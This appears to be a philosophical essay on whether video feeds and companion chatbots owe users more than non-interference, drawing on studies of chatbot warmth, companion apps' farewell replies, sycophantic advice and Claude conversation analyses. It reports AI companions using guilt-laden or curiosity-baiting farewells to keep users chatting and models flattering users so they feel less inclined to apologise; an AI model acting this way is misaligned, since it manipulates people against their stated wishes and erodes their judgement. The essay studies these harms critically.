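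The gap between liking and wanting also differs from the conflict in Frankfurt's addict, who wants the drug and wishes he didn't. Someone may take little pleasure in visiting a sick friend and still wholeheartedly want to go. So if Marek opens the chatbot more often in December than he did in January but enjoys it less, that is a reason to ask whether he stands by the habit, though it doesn't settle the answer.

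The month of conversations did not detectably improve psychosocial health. People who used warm models and people who used cold ones finished with the same emotional health, a measure that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, and did not differ significantly in loneliness or social connection. Warm models improved mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the political conversations improved emotional health somewhat and that the personal ones did not harm it.

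Enjoyment, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that warmth had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.3, so a little more warmth would have brought it to that peak.

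### Memory, availability and persona

A companion chatbot usually remembers past conversations, is available at any hour, and has a name and a character. Each of these features could plausibly strengthen attachment, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Memory did surprisingly little in Kirk and colleagues' trial. People clearly noticed it, but it didn't make the model more engaging or improve their health, though it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. The effect may have been weak because people can mistake warmth for memory. Those whose model remembered nothing still felt that it was more personalised if it was warm. The memory was also a set of summaries covering four weeks, and a year's worth might matter more.

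*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) reports that constant availability is a common theme in thousands of positive reviews of companion apps, along with emotional stability and a lack of judgement. Marek's sister is asleep at one in the morning and is sometimes in a bad mood. The chatbot is always available and never in a bad mood, which makes her look worse by comparison even though no one has criticised her. Kirk and colleagues limited all participants to short daily sessions, so their trial can't show how much constant availability adds.

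A chatbot's persona changes what people think they are dealing with. In the same trial, warmth moved people's view of the AI 14 points along a scale from tool to friend, one of its largest effects. After a month, warmth had also raised by 5 points their belief that AI systems really are conscious, though most people still thought these systems were not.

These effects can occur even when a chatbot isn't sold as a companion. *She's Like a Person but Better*, a 2025 study, drew on a survey of 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika and interviews with 30. It found that people moved between practical help and companionship on both. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

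### Saying goodbye to a companion

People who treat a chatbot as company often say goodbye before they close the app, which gives the operator a chance to keep them there. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond to such goodbyes. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four rounds of messages with a companion and then send a farewell. They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app.

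Across five of the six apps, the researchers classed 37.4 per cent of replies to users' farewells as manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion as physically holding the user back. A few ignored the farewell. These tactics appeared after only four rounds of messages, so they did not depend on a long relationship. The audit can't show whether the companies designed them or they emerged from training.

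To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

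| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

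Every tactic kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. Statistical tests suggested that people stayed out of curiosity when the companion hinted it had more to tell, and that anger led them to send more messages across all the tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in more than two-fifths they replied politely, as they might to a person who was making it awkward to go.

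Hinting that there was more to tell was the most effective tactic. It was also the safest for the company, since it made people no more likely to want to quit than a neutral goodbye did, so customers leaving in protest will not force companies to drop it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

These experiments show a change in what people do over the next minute or two, not in what they want. If anything, people acted against what they had just said they wanted. But an engagement log records only the extra minutes, and a system trained to maximise those minutes would learn to produce more such replies. Whether these replies breach non-interference depends on the definition of manipulation.

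### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery can alter what people want to do about the other people in their lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. When forum users had judged that the writer was, the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

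Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People who got the endorsing model were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply.

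Part of the explanation may be that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If Marek describes the birthday lunch and the conversation stays on how tired he was, it never covers what the afternoon was like for his sister.

Cheng and colleagues tested two obvious safeguards, and neither changed people's judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them as much as when they thought a person had written it. Replies that sounded neutral and machine-like also influenced them as much as warm ones. These findings are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' results, because that study measured attachment, while Cheng and colleagues measured people's views of a dispute. A friendly manner may bring Marek back to the chatbot, while its agreement with him changes what he thinks of his sister.

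People also rated the flattering model's replies as better and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. Preference models learn from this kind of approval.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical model making people more contrite than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check who later apologised.

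### Judgement and delegation in real conversations

Experiments can show that an effect exists, but not how often the conditions for it arise in everyday use. Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of what they call disempowerment potential:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a suspicion that colleagues are conspiring against them.
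- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements over to the AI, for example by asking it to decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate level of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

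In most of the flagged conversations, users got what they had asked for, such as a verdict on a partner or a script for a difficult message, and they rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues don't treat all deference as harmful, since people reasonably defer to doctors. They care whether a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values.

They also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This fits with people liking flattery, but it's weaker evidence than an experiment, because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The share was lower than average when users had acted on the AI's advice and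 showed signs of regretting it, but higher when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

In the main sample, about 0.048 per cent of conversations showed signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief, and 0.018 per cent showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, the kind of harm closest to a change in what someone wants.

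Their method could easily miss one, because it examines each conversation separately and depends on users giving some sign, such as regret, in that conversation. Someone who regrets a judgement a week later may never tell the chatbot. And a change that goes deep enough produces no regret. If a year of sympathetic replies has led Marek to believe that grown-up siblings owe each other nothing, he will not complain that his values have been distorted, because by his present values everything is fine. Detecting the change would require knowing what he thought before those conversations.

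### How an agreeable companion changes a self-image

What people want depends partly on who they think they are. For example, a man who thinks of himself as a singer has a reason to go to rehearsal that he would lack if he didn't. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger (2026) starts from the fact that people learn what they are like from others. Someone whose friends laugh at his jokes comes to think that he is funny.

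An AI companion is a poor source of this kind of information. It tends to be agreeable, so a user who is cruel to it may not meet the anger or rejection that would make him realize he was being cruel. It also has only the information the user chooses to share. When Marek says he never cared for choral singing, the chatbot has no evidence that he is wrong, while his sister remembers how he used to talk about the Christmas concert.

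Leuenberger also argues that a relationship without risk or compromise gives a person less to build an identity on, and that getting used to a companion that needs no empathy may make human relationships harder. The companion's operator can also change it at any time. When Replika's operator altered the personality of its chatbots, some users described the experience as heartbreaking.

The same features can help people understand themselves. A conversation that is entirely about the user can work like a diary, and it's easier to admit something embarrassing to a listener that won't judge. People can try out a side of themselves that they would hide from friends. Leuenberger thinks such conversations can even expose self-deception, although a companion that agrees with everything will often reinforce it. Which effect is stronger will vary from person to person. She infers the likely effects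 from how companions are designed, and nobody has yet tracked users' self-images over a year to see whether she is right.

The kind of use probably matters more than the amount. In Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?*, the researcher Toral-Manson contrasts someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day about train times with someone who tells it about their day every night. Toral-Manson expects any effect on the self to show up in the person who confides in the chatbot, who misses the disagreement that leads people to reconsider who they are.

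### Relief from loneliness

For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no conversation at all. De Freitas and colleagues criticize the apps, but they also cite their own earlier research, which found that AI companions reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Muldoon and Parke likewise acknowledge evidence that companions offer cheap, accessible emotional support.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Kirk and colleagues' trial, which found no benefit. Their main comparison was between warm and cold chatbots, so it would miss any benefit that people get from both. Loneliness might also ease during a conversation, or over a week of them, without changing much over a month. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, many of whom weren't very lonely. But Sharma and colleagues cite a second randomised trial of sustained AI use that also found no lasting gain in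 well-being.

The trial found no sign that warm chatbots damaged people's social lives either. The measure of social connection should have fallen if the chatbots had caused many participants to lose touch with friends and family, and it didn't. But participants used the chatbots for only ten minutes a day over four weeks, far less than Marek did in his year, and they could not stay up talking until one in the morning.

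## What non-interference forbids and what it allows

Suppose Marek writes to both companies in December to complain about his year. Each could reply that it left him alone, because he chose to install its product, nobody lied to him about it, and he can delete it tonight. The strength of this reply depends on what leaving someone alone involves.

### Three versions of the standard

The weakest version of non-interference forbids only coercion. An operator would coerce Marek if it left him no acceptable alternative to staying, for example by threatening to publish his private chats if he cancelled. Few consumer apps do anything like that. An app that hides its cancel button behind six menus makes leaving tedious but doesn't force anyone to stay, so this version allows it.

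A stronger version also forbids deception and manipulation. This is the standard that Marek's two operators supposedly met.

The strongest version of non-interference adds that an operator must not weaken a user's capacity for self-government, which includes the attention, memory and self-control that people need to set goals and pursue them. A company could breach this version with an honest product if using it left people unable to read a page without reaching for their phones. The duty is still negative, because the operator must not damage this capacity but need not improve it.

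### Why refraining might be enough

Aylsworth and Castro (2022), in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, apply the strongest version to software developers and go no further. An attention ecologist, in their sense, is someone who helps other people use technology deliberately and in keeping with their own goals. The argument has five steps:

1. Kant's formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to set oneself ends, which is close to what philosophers now call personal autonomy.
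2. Compulsive phone use weakens this capacity. It impairs attention and self-control, and it creates habits that conflict with people's own goals.
3. People therefore have a duty to protect each other's autonomy in the use of technology, both by helping and by not leading anyone into compulsive use.
4. What the duty demands depends on the relationship. Parents and teachers must actively promote autonomy, because developing it is one of the aims of parenting and teaching.
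5. Making software has no such aim. Developers must not undermine users' autonomy, but they don't have to cultivate it.

Kant's own view seems to conflict with step 3. He held that people have a duty to pursue their own perfection and the happiness of others, but not the perfection of others, because only the person concerned can set their own ends. Helping Marek control his phone habit looks like an attempt to perfect him. Aylsworth and Castro offer three replies. Kant may have been wrong, since we can remove obstacles to someone's ends without choosing those ends for them. He may have overstated his view, since elsewhere he includes people's moral well-being in the happiness that others should promote. Or the duty may be purely negative, like Kant's duty to avoid "giving scandal", which means tempting people into things that would later trouble their conscience. The last reply is enough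 for companies, because it doesn't require them to improve anyone.

In the example behind step 4, a phone keeps interrupting a stranger's work in a café, and it would be disrespectful for another customer to walk over and tell the stranger how to manage it. Aylsworth and Castro quote the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that nobody can choose another person's ends for them, but that "parents, teachers, friends, and politicians" should put people in a good position to choose. Korsgaard's list doesn't include software companies, so on this reasoning the video company is more like the other customer than like Marek's mother. It doesn't know what he hoped to do with his life, and he never asked it to take an interest.

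A negative duty of this kind is strict. Parents can choose how to promote a child's autonomy, but Kant allows no exceptions to the ban on treating people as mere means. Aylsworth and Castro illustrate a breach with the method in Nir Eyal's design guide *Hooked*. An app prompts the user to do something, gives an unpredictable reward, then gets the user to invest some effort, which makes the next prompt more effective. A developer who uses this method to maximise viewing time wrongs users even if they enjoy the app. The same method can be harmless in an app that reminds someone of their streak of German lessons, if they want to learn German and would endorse how the app gave them the urge to check it.

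*Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2024) adds that disrespect can wrong someone without harming them. It borrows an example from the philosopher James Woodward, in which an airline refuses to sell a Black man a ticket because of his race and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life but still wronged him. By the same reasoning, Marek could have a valid complaint without proving that he is worse off in December.

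This is a strong case that a negative duty is enough. Such a duty gives every user a definite claim, and it doesn't require any company to decide what would be good for Marek. But steps 2 and 5 are open to challenge.

Some of the evidence for step 2 is experimental, such as findings that notifications hurt performance on tasks that need concentration. Much of the rest is correlational, such as the link between heavy phone use and depression, and doesn't show what causes what. Aylsworth and Castro also cite a survey in which 39 per cent of respondents, and 60 per cent of those aged 18 to 34, said they used their phones more than they wanted to. That shows that these respondents' phone use conflicts with their own goals, but not that they have become less able to pursue goals.

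Step 5 relies on the aim of a role, but Aylsworth and Castro also say that the duty to promote autonomy arises when one person has power over another's ends. A company that chooses what Marek watches every evening has some of that power. The step is even weaker for companion chatbots, because the 2024 book extends the positive duty to close friends, and Replika's maker advertises it as "The AI companion who cares".

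Even the duty not to interfere would take some work to fulfil. An operator that must not weaken its users' self-control has to find out whether it is doing so, just as a factory that must not poison a river has to test its waste water.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

How much a ban on manipulation covers depends on how manipulation is defined. De Freitas and colleagues apply the word to emotional messages that arrive just after a user has said goodbye and exploit emotional vulnerability to override the wish to leave. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended a rival view, that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A companion that begs Marek to stay hides very little, so a ban based on their definition may not cover it.

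In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), the philosopher Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden. One of his counterexamples is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. His tactic is manipulative even though it is obvious. The hidden-influence view also implies that a salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulated anyone would then depend on how alert the customer was, and governments would have a reason to train customers instead of restraining salesmen.

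Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, a person acts manipulatively if they use some method to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. For example, a meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see a reason to pause, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app.

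Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames carelessness "indifference" because many manipulators plan with great care. He also defines manipulation by the function of the method instead of the manipulator's intentions, so a system can be manipulative even if no one at the company meant it to be. For example, YouTube's system for choosing the next video picks whatever will keep people watching, whether or not the video gives them any reason to watch.

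If Klenk is right, a ban on manipulation requires much more of Marek's operators than honesty. They would have to choose clips and replies because they help him see his reasons, not just because they hold his attention. This comes close to a duty of support but falls short of one, since an operator could comply without helping Marek reconsider a preference he already holds or keeping a record of how his feed has shifted since January.

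Klenk accepts that many ordinary sales are manipulative under the wider definition, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. Parents, for example, often have to get small children to do things without making them understand why. But if some manipulation is acceptable, "never manipulate" cannot be a strict rule, and anyone who objects to the feed must also explain why its manipulation is wrong. A narrow definition would keep the rule strict, but most feeds would then be exempt from it.

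The definition also has an odd result for chatbots. Suppose the chatbot gives Marek excellent reasons to ring his sister, but selected them only because they would keep him talking to it. On Klenk's view that is manipulation, although an identical reply selected for a better purpose would not be. Klenk accepts the same result for a politician who uses rational arguments only because they win votes. He also says it remains a challenge to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

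### Four cases

The table applies the three versions to four kinds of influence that researchers have studied in feeds and chatbots. Each version also forbids everything the weaker ones forbid, so the last column lists only what the ban on weakening self-government adds.

| Case | No coercion | No deception or manipulation | What "no weakening" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion's guilt-laden farewell | Allowed | Forbidden, unless manipulation has to be hidden | Little, for a single farewell |
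| Slow drift of wants in a feed | Allowed | Allowed, except on Klenk's definition | Nothing, unless the drift impairs attention or self-control |
| Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less | Allowed | Mostly allowed, except on Klenk's definition | An objection, if the user can't act on a decision to stop |
| Approved advice that displaces judgement | Allowed | Allowed if honest, except on Klenk's definition | An objection, if the user becomes less able to judge |

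The farewells are the easiest case. Marek says goodnight, and the companion replies that it will be lonely without him. He can still close the app, so the reply doesn't coerce him, but it works against a wish he has just stated. Even someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could object that the reply is deceptive, if it leads Marek to believe the software suffers. The tactic is also likely to reach the most engaged users most often. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real conversations and found that people said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of chats, and that the share rose with the number of messages.

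Slow drift is much harder to condemn. The app never lied to Marek, and he chose to watch each clip. Although his goals have changed by December, he can still concentrate, plan and set goals as well as he could in January. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, a post in the same blog series as Klenk's 2024 piece, describes a large grey area between persuasion and coercion, not all of which is manipulation, and much of Marek's year falls in that area.

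A more worrying kind of drift is value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when a simple score gradually replaces a richer value. Suppose Marek began posting his own restorations and by autumn was choosing bikes by how many likes they would bring. Aylsworth and Castro think value capture can undermine autonomy in Christman's sense, because people would often reject the process if they reflected on it. But someone could undergo it with their attention and self-control intact, so the ban on weakening would cover it only on a broad reading of self-government.

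The usual defence of a product is that people keep coming back because they enjoy it, but this starts to fail when they want it more and like it less. A chatbot deceives its users if it claims to have had experiences, but not merely by being warm. Whether that warmth weakens users' self-government depends on whether they can still stop using the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found signs of growing attachment, which is not the same as a loss of control. The ban on weakening self-government begins to apply if Marek decides every Sunday to give up the chatbot and is using it again by Tuesday.

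Advice is similar. If Marek asks the chatbot what to write to his sister and sends its answer unchanged, he has delegated a decision, and people can delegate without losing an ability. His own clients hand him their books and still run their businesses well. The worry is that after a year of this he won't be able to work out what he thinks about a quarrel without asking the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so their findings can't show whether this happens. The strongest version may well forbid both this case and the growing want, but only if long-term studies find that people's capacities have declined.

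### No neutral ranking to fall back on

One argument that non-interference leaves a gap is that an operator can't avoid influencing users. The video app has to show Marek something. If it puts the newest clips first, accounts that post often will take up more of his screen. As the blog post *The Political Effects of Twitter's Feed Algorithm* points out, reverse-chronological order is also an algorithm, though a simple one. A chatbot can't easily stay out of Marek's quarrel with his sister either, because even a reply that takes no side has to emphasize some parts of his story and skip others.

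Asking users how they want the feed to work doesn't produce a neutral option either. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) concludes that designers who use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, still make consequential choices about values. If the app let Marek vote on its ranking formula, its designers would have to decide whether to ask him on a Sunday morning or at midnight, whether his January answers should count once he has changed his mind, and how to weigh his vote against the votes of people who make the clips. Users might also misreport what they want to get a better result.

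Non-interference never required an operator to have no influence, so the fact that the operator has to influence Marek somehow doesn't mean it ought to influence him for the better. Friends, books and advertising shape people too, and Brown acknowledges that recommendations from other people also help to make us who we are. A friend with a garage could have given Marek the same longing for a motorcycle without owing him anything for it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* states that "not all influence is wrong". A bookseller has to put some book in the window and wrongs nobody by choosing a thriller. An operator can likewise avoid the forbidden kinds of influence and choose freely among the rest.

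The comparison is limited because a feed adapts to Marek's behavior, while a novel or a bus-stop poster doesn't. A friend also adapts to him, but he can argue with a friend, and the friend isn't running the same experiment on millions of other people. These differences don't prove that a feed's influence is wrong, but an operator can't establish that it is acceptable just by comparing it to the bookseller's.

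The lack of a neutral option is a bigger problem for the strongest version, because whether an app weakens a user depends on what it is compared with. Marek may concentrate worse than he did before he installed the app, but better than he would have after a year on a rival app. If rivals were the standard, every company could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is fairer to compare Marek with how he would have been without the app. Randomised trials can estimate that difference for a group of users, though not for Marek in particular.

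### Consent from wants the product helped to form

The companies can also say that Marek agreed to all this and still does. He opens the feed every evening and prefers the chatbot to his sister. The objection is that the products helped make him willing, and a company can't justify changing someone by citing approval that the change produced.

The strength of the objection depends on what the consent is supposed to justify. A company that cites the consent might mean that Marek is better off because he gets what he wants, or that the decision is his whether or not he is better off.

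Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, challenge the claim about welfare. In the usual account, recommender systems estimate what users prefer to find items that are good for them, so satisfying preferences becomes the measure of how well off people are. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent theory of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of research in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore question whether recommender systems have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes the same habit among engineers who evaluate these systems. Using standard measures such as click-through rates, they treat what users do as the truth about whether users are satisfied, even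 though the systems can reshape the behaviour being measured.

The problem gets worse when a system changes the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose Marek could use either of two feeds. One would keep him interested in choral music, and the other would turn him into a motorcycle enthusiast. By December, he would rate the clips on whichever feed he used 9 out of 10. Each feed would satisfy the preferences it helped to form, so we couldn't use the ratings to choose between them. If he rated the second feed's clips 10, that feed would count as better, even if it had made him lose interest in everything that was harder to supply. We could avoid this by judging both feeds by the preferences he started with in January, but then no new taste could ever count as an improvement. We can rank feeds by preference satisfaction only after deciding which preferences count, and we need some other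 standard to decide that.

This undermines the claim that operators benefit people simply by giving them what they want, but not the claim that the decision belongs to Marek, which holds even if he chooses badly. That leaves only the argument from shaped consent against the second claim, and there is a good reply to it. All consent comes from preferences that something helped to form, so if shaping were enough to cancel consent, no one could consent to anything. When a woman accepts a proposal after two years of courtship, her partner has done a great deal to produce the feelings that lead her to accept, and nobody thinks her acceptance is void.

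A narrower version of the argument still holds, because consent also depends on how the shaping happened and what the person knew about it. When Marek first agreed to use the video app and the chatbot in January, neither had influenced him yet, but he may not have known that they could change what he cared about. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations* cites research by Dokoupil and Peska, who found that users' beliefs about the goals of recommender systems differ substantially from what the systems optimise. Consent based on such a mistake is weak, even if the company never said anything false.

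Operators could do a lot to address this with a plain warning at installation, which is a small addition to a duty not to deceive. But a warning has limits, because in January Marek can't fully judge a change he hasn't been through, and by December the products have influenced his judgment. People who emigrate or have children face the same problem, and others still respect their decisions. So the narrower argument supports a duty to inform users, and perhaps to ask them again later, but it doesn't show that consent to a feed is worthless.

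### What remains after the influence stops

Suppose the video company reforms and starts ranking clips in a way that nobody could object to. Marek still follows eleven people who restore motorcycles, and another tenor still has his place in the choir. The experiment on X suggests that such effects can last, since people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced to them.

A duty of restraint can still require the company to act, because breaching a negative duty normally creates a duty to repair the damage. People have a duty not to break their neighbours' windows, and someone who breaks one has to pay for the glass. If the company manipulated Marek into following those accounts, it may owe him help in undoing the effects, without owing support to users in general.

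The company would have to offer Marek any repair and let him decide whether to accept it. He now likes the people he follows, so deleting them from his feed to restore his January tastes would interfere with him again. The company could instead show him which accounts he found through its recommendations and let him drop any he no longer wants. In practice, this would look much like the supportive features that a defender of non-interference says the company doesn't owe.

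The video company has a duty of repair only if it did something wrong. If it drew Marek towards motorcycles through permissible influence, it has nothing to repair, however long the change lasts. The teacher who first got him to sing also had a decades-long effect on what he wanted, and owes him nothing for it. If the company owes him help with what he now wants, that duty must have a basis other than a past wrong.

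## Five reasons why support might be owed

Writers on the subject have proposed at least five other reasons for such a duty. These are based on what people need to run their own lives, the power a company has over those who depend on it, the role a company claims for its product, the loyalty professionals owe their clients, and the standards of a good relationship. Some of these reasons apply more to one product than another, so the company behind Marek's chatbot may owe him more than the company behind his feed does.

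### What a person needs to be autonomous

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that leaving people alone is not enough to make them autonomous. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Non-interference protects independence from other people's coercion and manipulation, but it does not provide missing abilities or options. Raz gives the examples of a man who has fallen into a pit and has only trivial choices, and a woman on a desert island who spends every moment evading a wild animal that is hunting her. No other person is interfering with either of them, yet neither can lead a life of their own choosing.

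Floyd (2016) explains in *Raz on practical reason and political morality* that Raz derives three duties from these conditions. People must tolerate each other's ways of life, help to create the inner capacities that an autonomous life requires, and provide an adequate range of options. Raz writes that these duties "go far beyond the negative duties of non-interference". He also counts some failures to help people as harming them. In a passage quoted by Tahzib in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, Raz says that a government's failure to provide adequate options "will harm those it is meant to benefit".

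A video app gives its users plenty of options, but Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that adding options doesn't always serve a person's autonomy. Some options are enticing, meaning that people tend to take them once they are available, and these can lead people down a path they didn't want to take when they considered it beforehand. The nightly feed may be such an option for Marek, but the motorcycle may still serve his autonomy, because Wall also thinks that people have an interest in discovering new ways of living, some of which will entice them.

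Other options exist only while enough people take them up. Raz's chapter *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986) holds that autonomy requires acceptable options, which require collective goods. A choir is plausibly such a good. If feeds keep enough singers at home, a town can lose its choir, and even people who never installed the app can no longer join one there, although no operator has interfered with anyone.

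Relational theorists add a condition that Raz's list doesn't make explicit. Mackenzie (2008), in *Relational Autonomy, Normative Authority and Perfectionism*, holds that autonomy involves a kind of authority over one's own life. On Stoljar's reading in *Autonomy*, this authority depends on attitudes such as self-trust and self-worth, which other people can build up or damage. Mackenzie contrasts two patients. Ms B., paralysed from the neck down, asks her doctors to switch off her ventilator because she is convinced that her life can no longer be meaningful to her. Mrs H., whose husband left her after she lost a leg to bone cancer, cannot see her life as worth living apart from him. Explaining the medical options to Mrs H. more clearly would not restore her self-worth.

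Stoljar concludes that respecting the autonomy of participants in medical research requires more than informed consent. Researchers must also offer them meaningful options and treat them in ways that strengthen their confidence in their own judgement. A chatbot operator with a similar duty would have to find out whether a year of advice had left Marek more or less able to trust his own view of a quarrel.

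Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, asks for less, starting from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard textbook of biomedical ethics rather than from Raz or the relational theorists. In that tradition, respect for autonomy includes a negative obligation not to control people's decisions and a positive obligation to disclose information that helps them decide for themselves. Doctors breach the positive obligation if they use an AI's treatment recommendations without telling their patients. A video company could meet the equivalent obligation by telling Marek what its ranking rewards and, plausibly, how his own feed has changed since January.

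Varshney also suggests using the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess individuals, to measure how well recommender systems respect autonomy. It covers how far people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how well they resist control by others. Averaging the answers of a system's users would give a score for the system. An operator could then randomly assign users to two rankings and compare the averages. But the questionnaire measures a general trait, so it could miss a change in one particular want.

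The argument from autonomy applies to feeds, assistants and companions, because people need these conditions whichever product they use. Its weakness is that it leaves open who must provide them. Raz mostly has governments in mind, which can use taxes to support minority religions, cultures and art forms. A video company can reply that it sells entertainment and that someone else should support these things.

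Raz's principle applies to people in general, so companies can't treat it as purely the state's concern. But a duty that everyone shares doesn't give Marek a claim against one company in particular. Floyd also objects that, on Raz's own theory of practical reason, people may reasonably choose between worthwhile goals according to their tastes and commitments, so an opera lover may reasonably not want to fund a minority art form. A company could say the same about features that don't serve its goals. The argument therefore makes a good case for disclosure, which only the operator can provide, but it supports at most an imperfect duty to offer broader help.

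Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable "only if exercised in pursuit of the good" (quoted by Penner in *Taking Raz Seriously*). A company that accepted this would have to judge which of Marek's pursuits were good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds the claim too strong, and the case for supporting autonomy doesn't need it. An operator can show Marek how his feed has changed without deciding whether singing is better than restoring motorcycles.

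### Power over people who depend on you

The philosopher Robert Goodin offers a principle for deciding who owes the help. It says that a party has a special responsibility to protect other people's interests when they are vulnerable to its actions and choices (from a 1985 book, quoted in Susser's 2019 *Invisible Influence*). As stated, the principle applies even to a party that didn't cause the vulnerability. A swimmer in trouble has a claim on whoever is on the beach, and a company that sold him a boat trip and left him in deep water would have even less excuse for ignoring him. An operator that encourages users to depend on its product, and earns money when they do, resembles that company.

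Susser applies the principle to choice architecture, the setting in which people make a decision. In an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*, cafeteria customers tend to take the food at eye level, so whoever arranges the shelves influences what they eat. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in. Websites and apps already do this, using what they know about each user. People also stop noticing a tool once they are used to it, as a carpenter thinks about the nail and not the hammer, so they seldom think about how an app has arranged their options.

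This gives designers a great deal of power over people who can't easily see them using it. Susser compares designers to parents, guardians and others who must act in the interests of the people they make decisions for. He asks companies to disclose what their systems are for and how they work, and sometimes to make a system's influence visible even if that makes the product less smooth to use. He also wants to hold designers to the highest standard of care, which would require them to create systems that "beyond any doubt advance users' interests".

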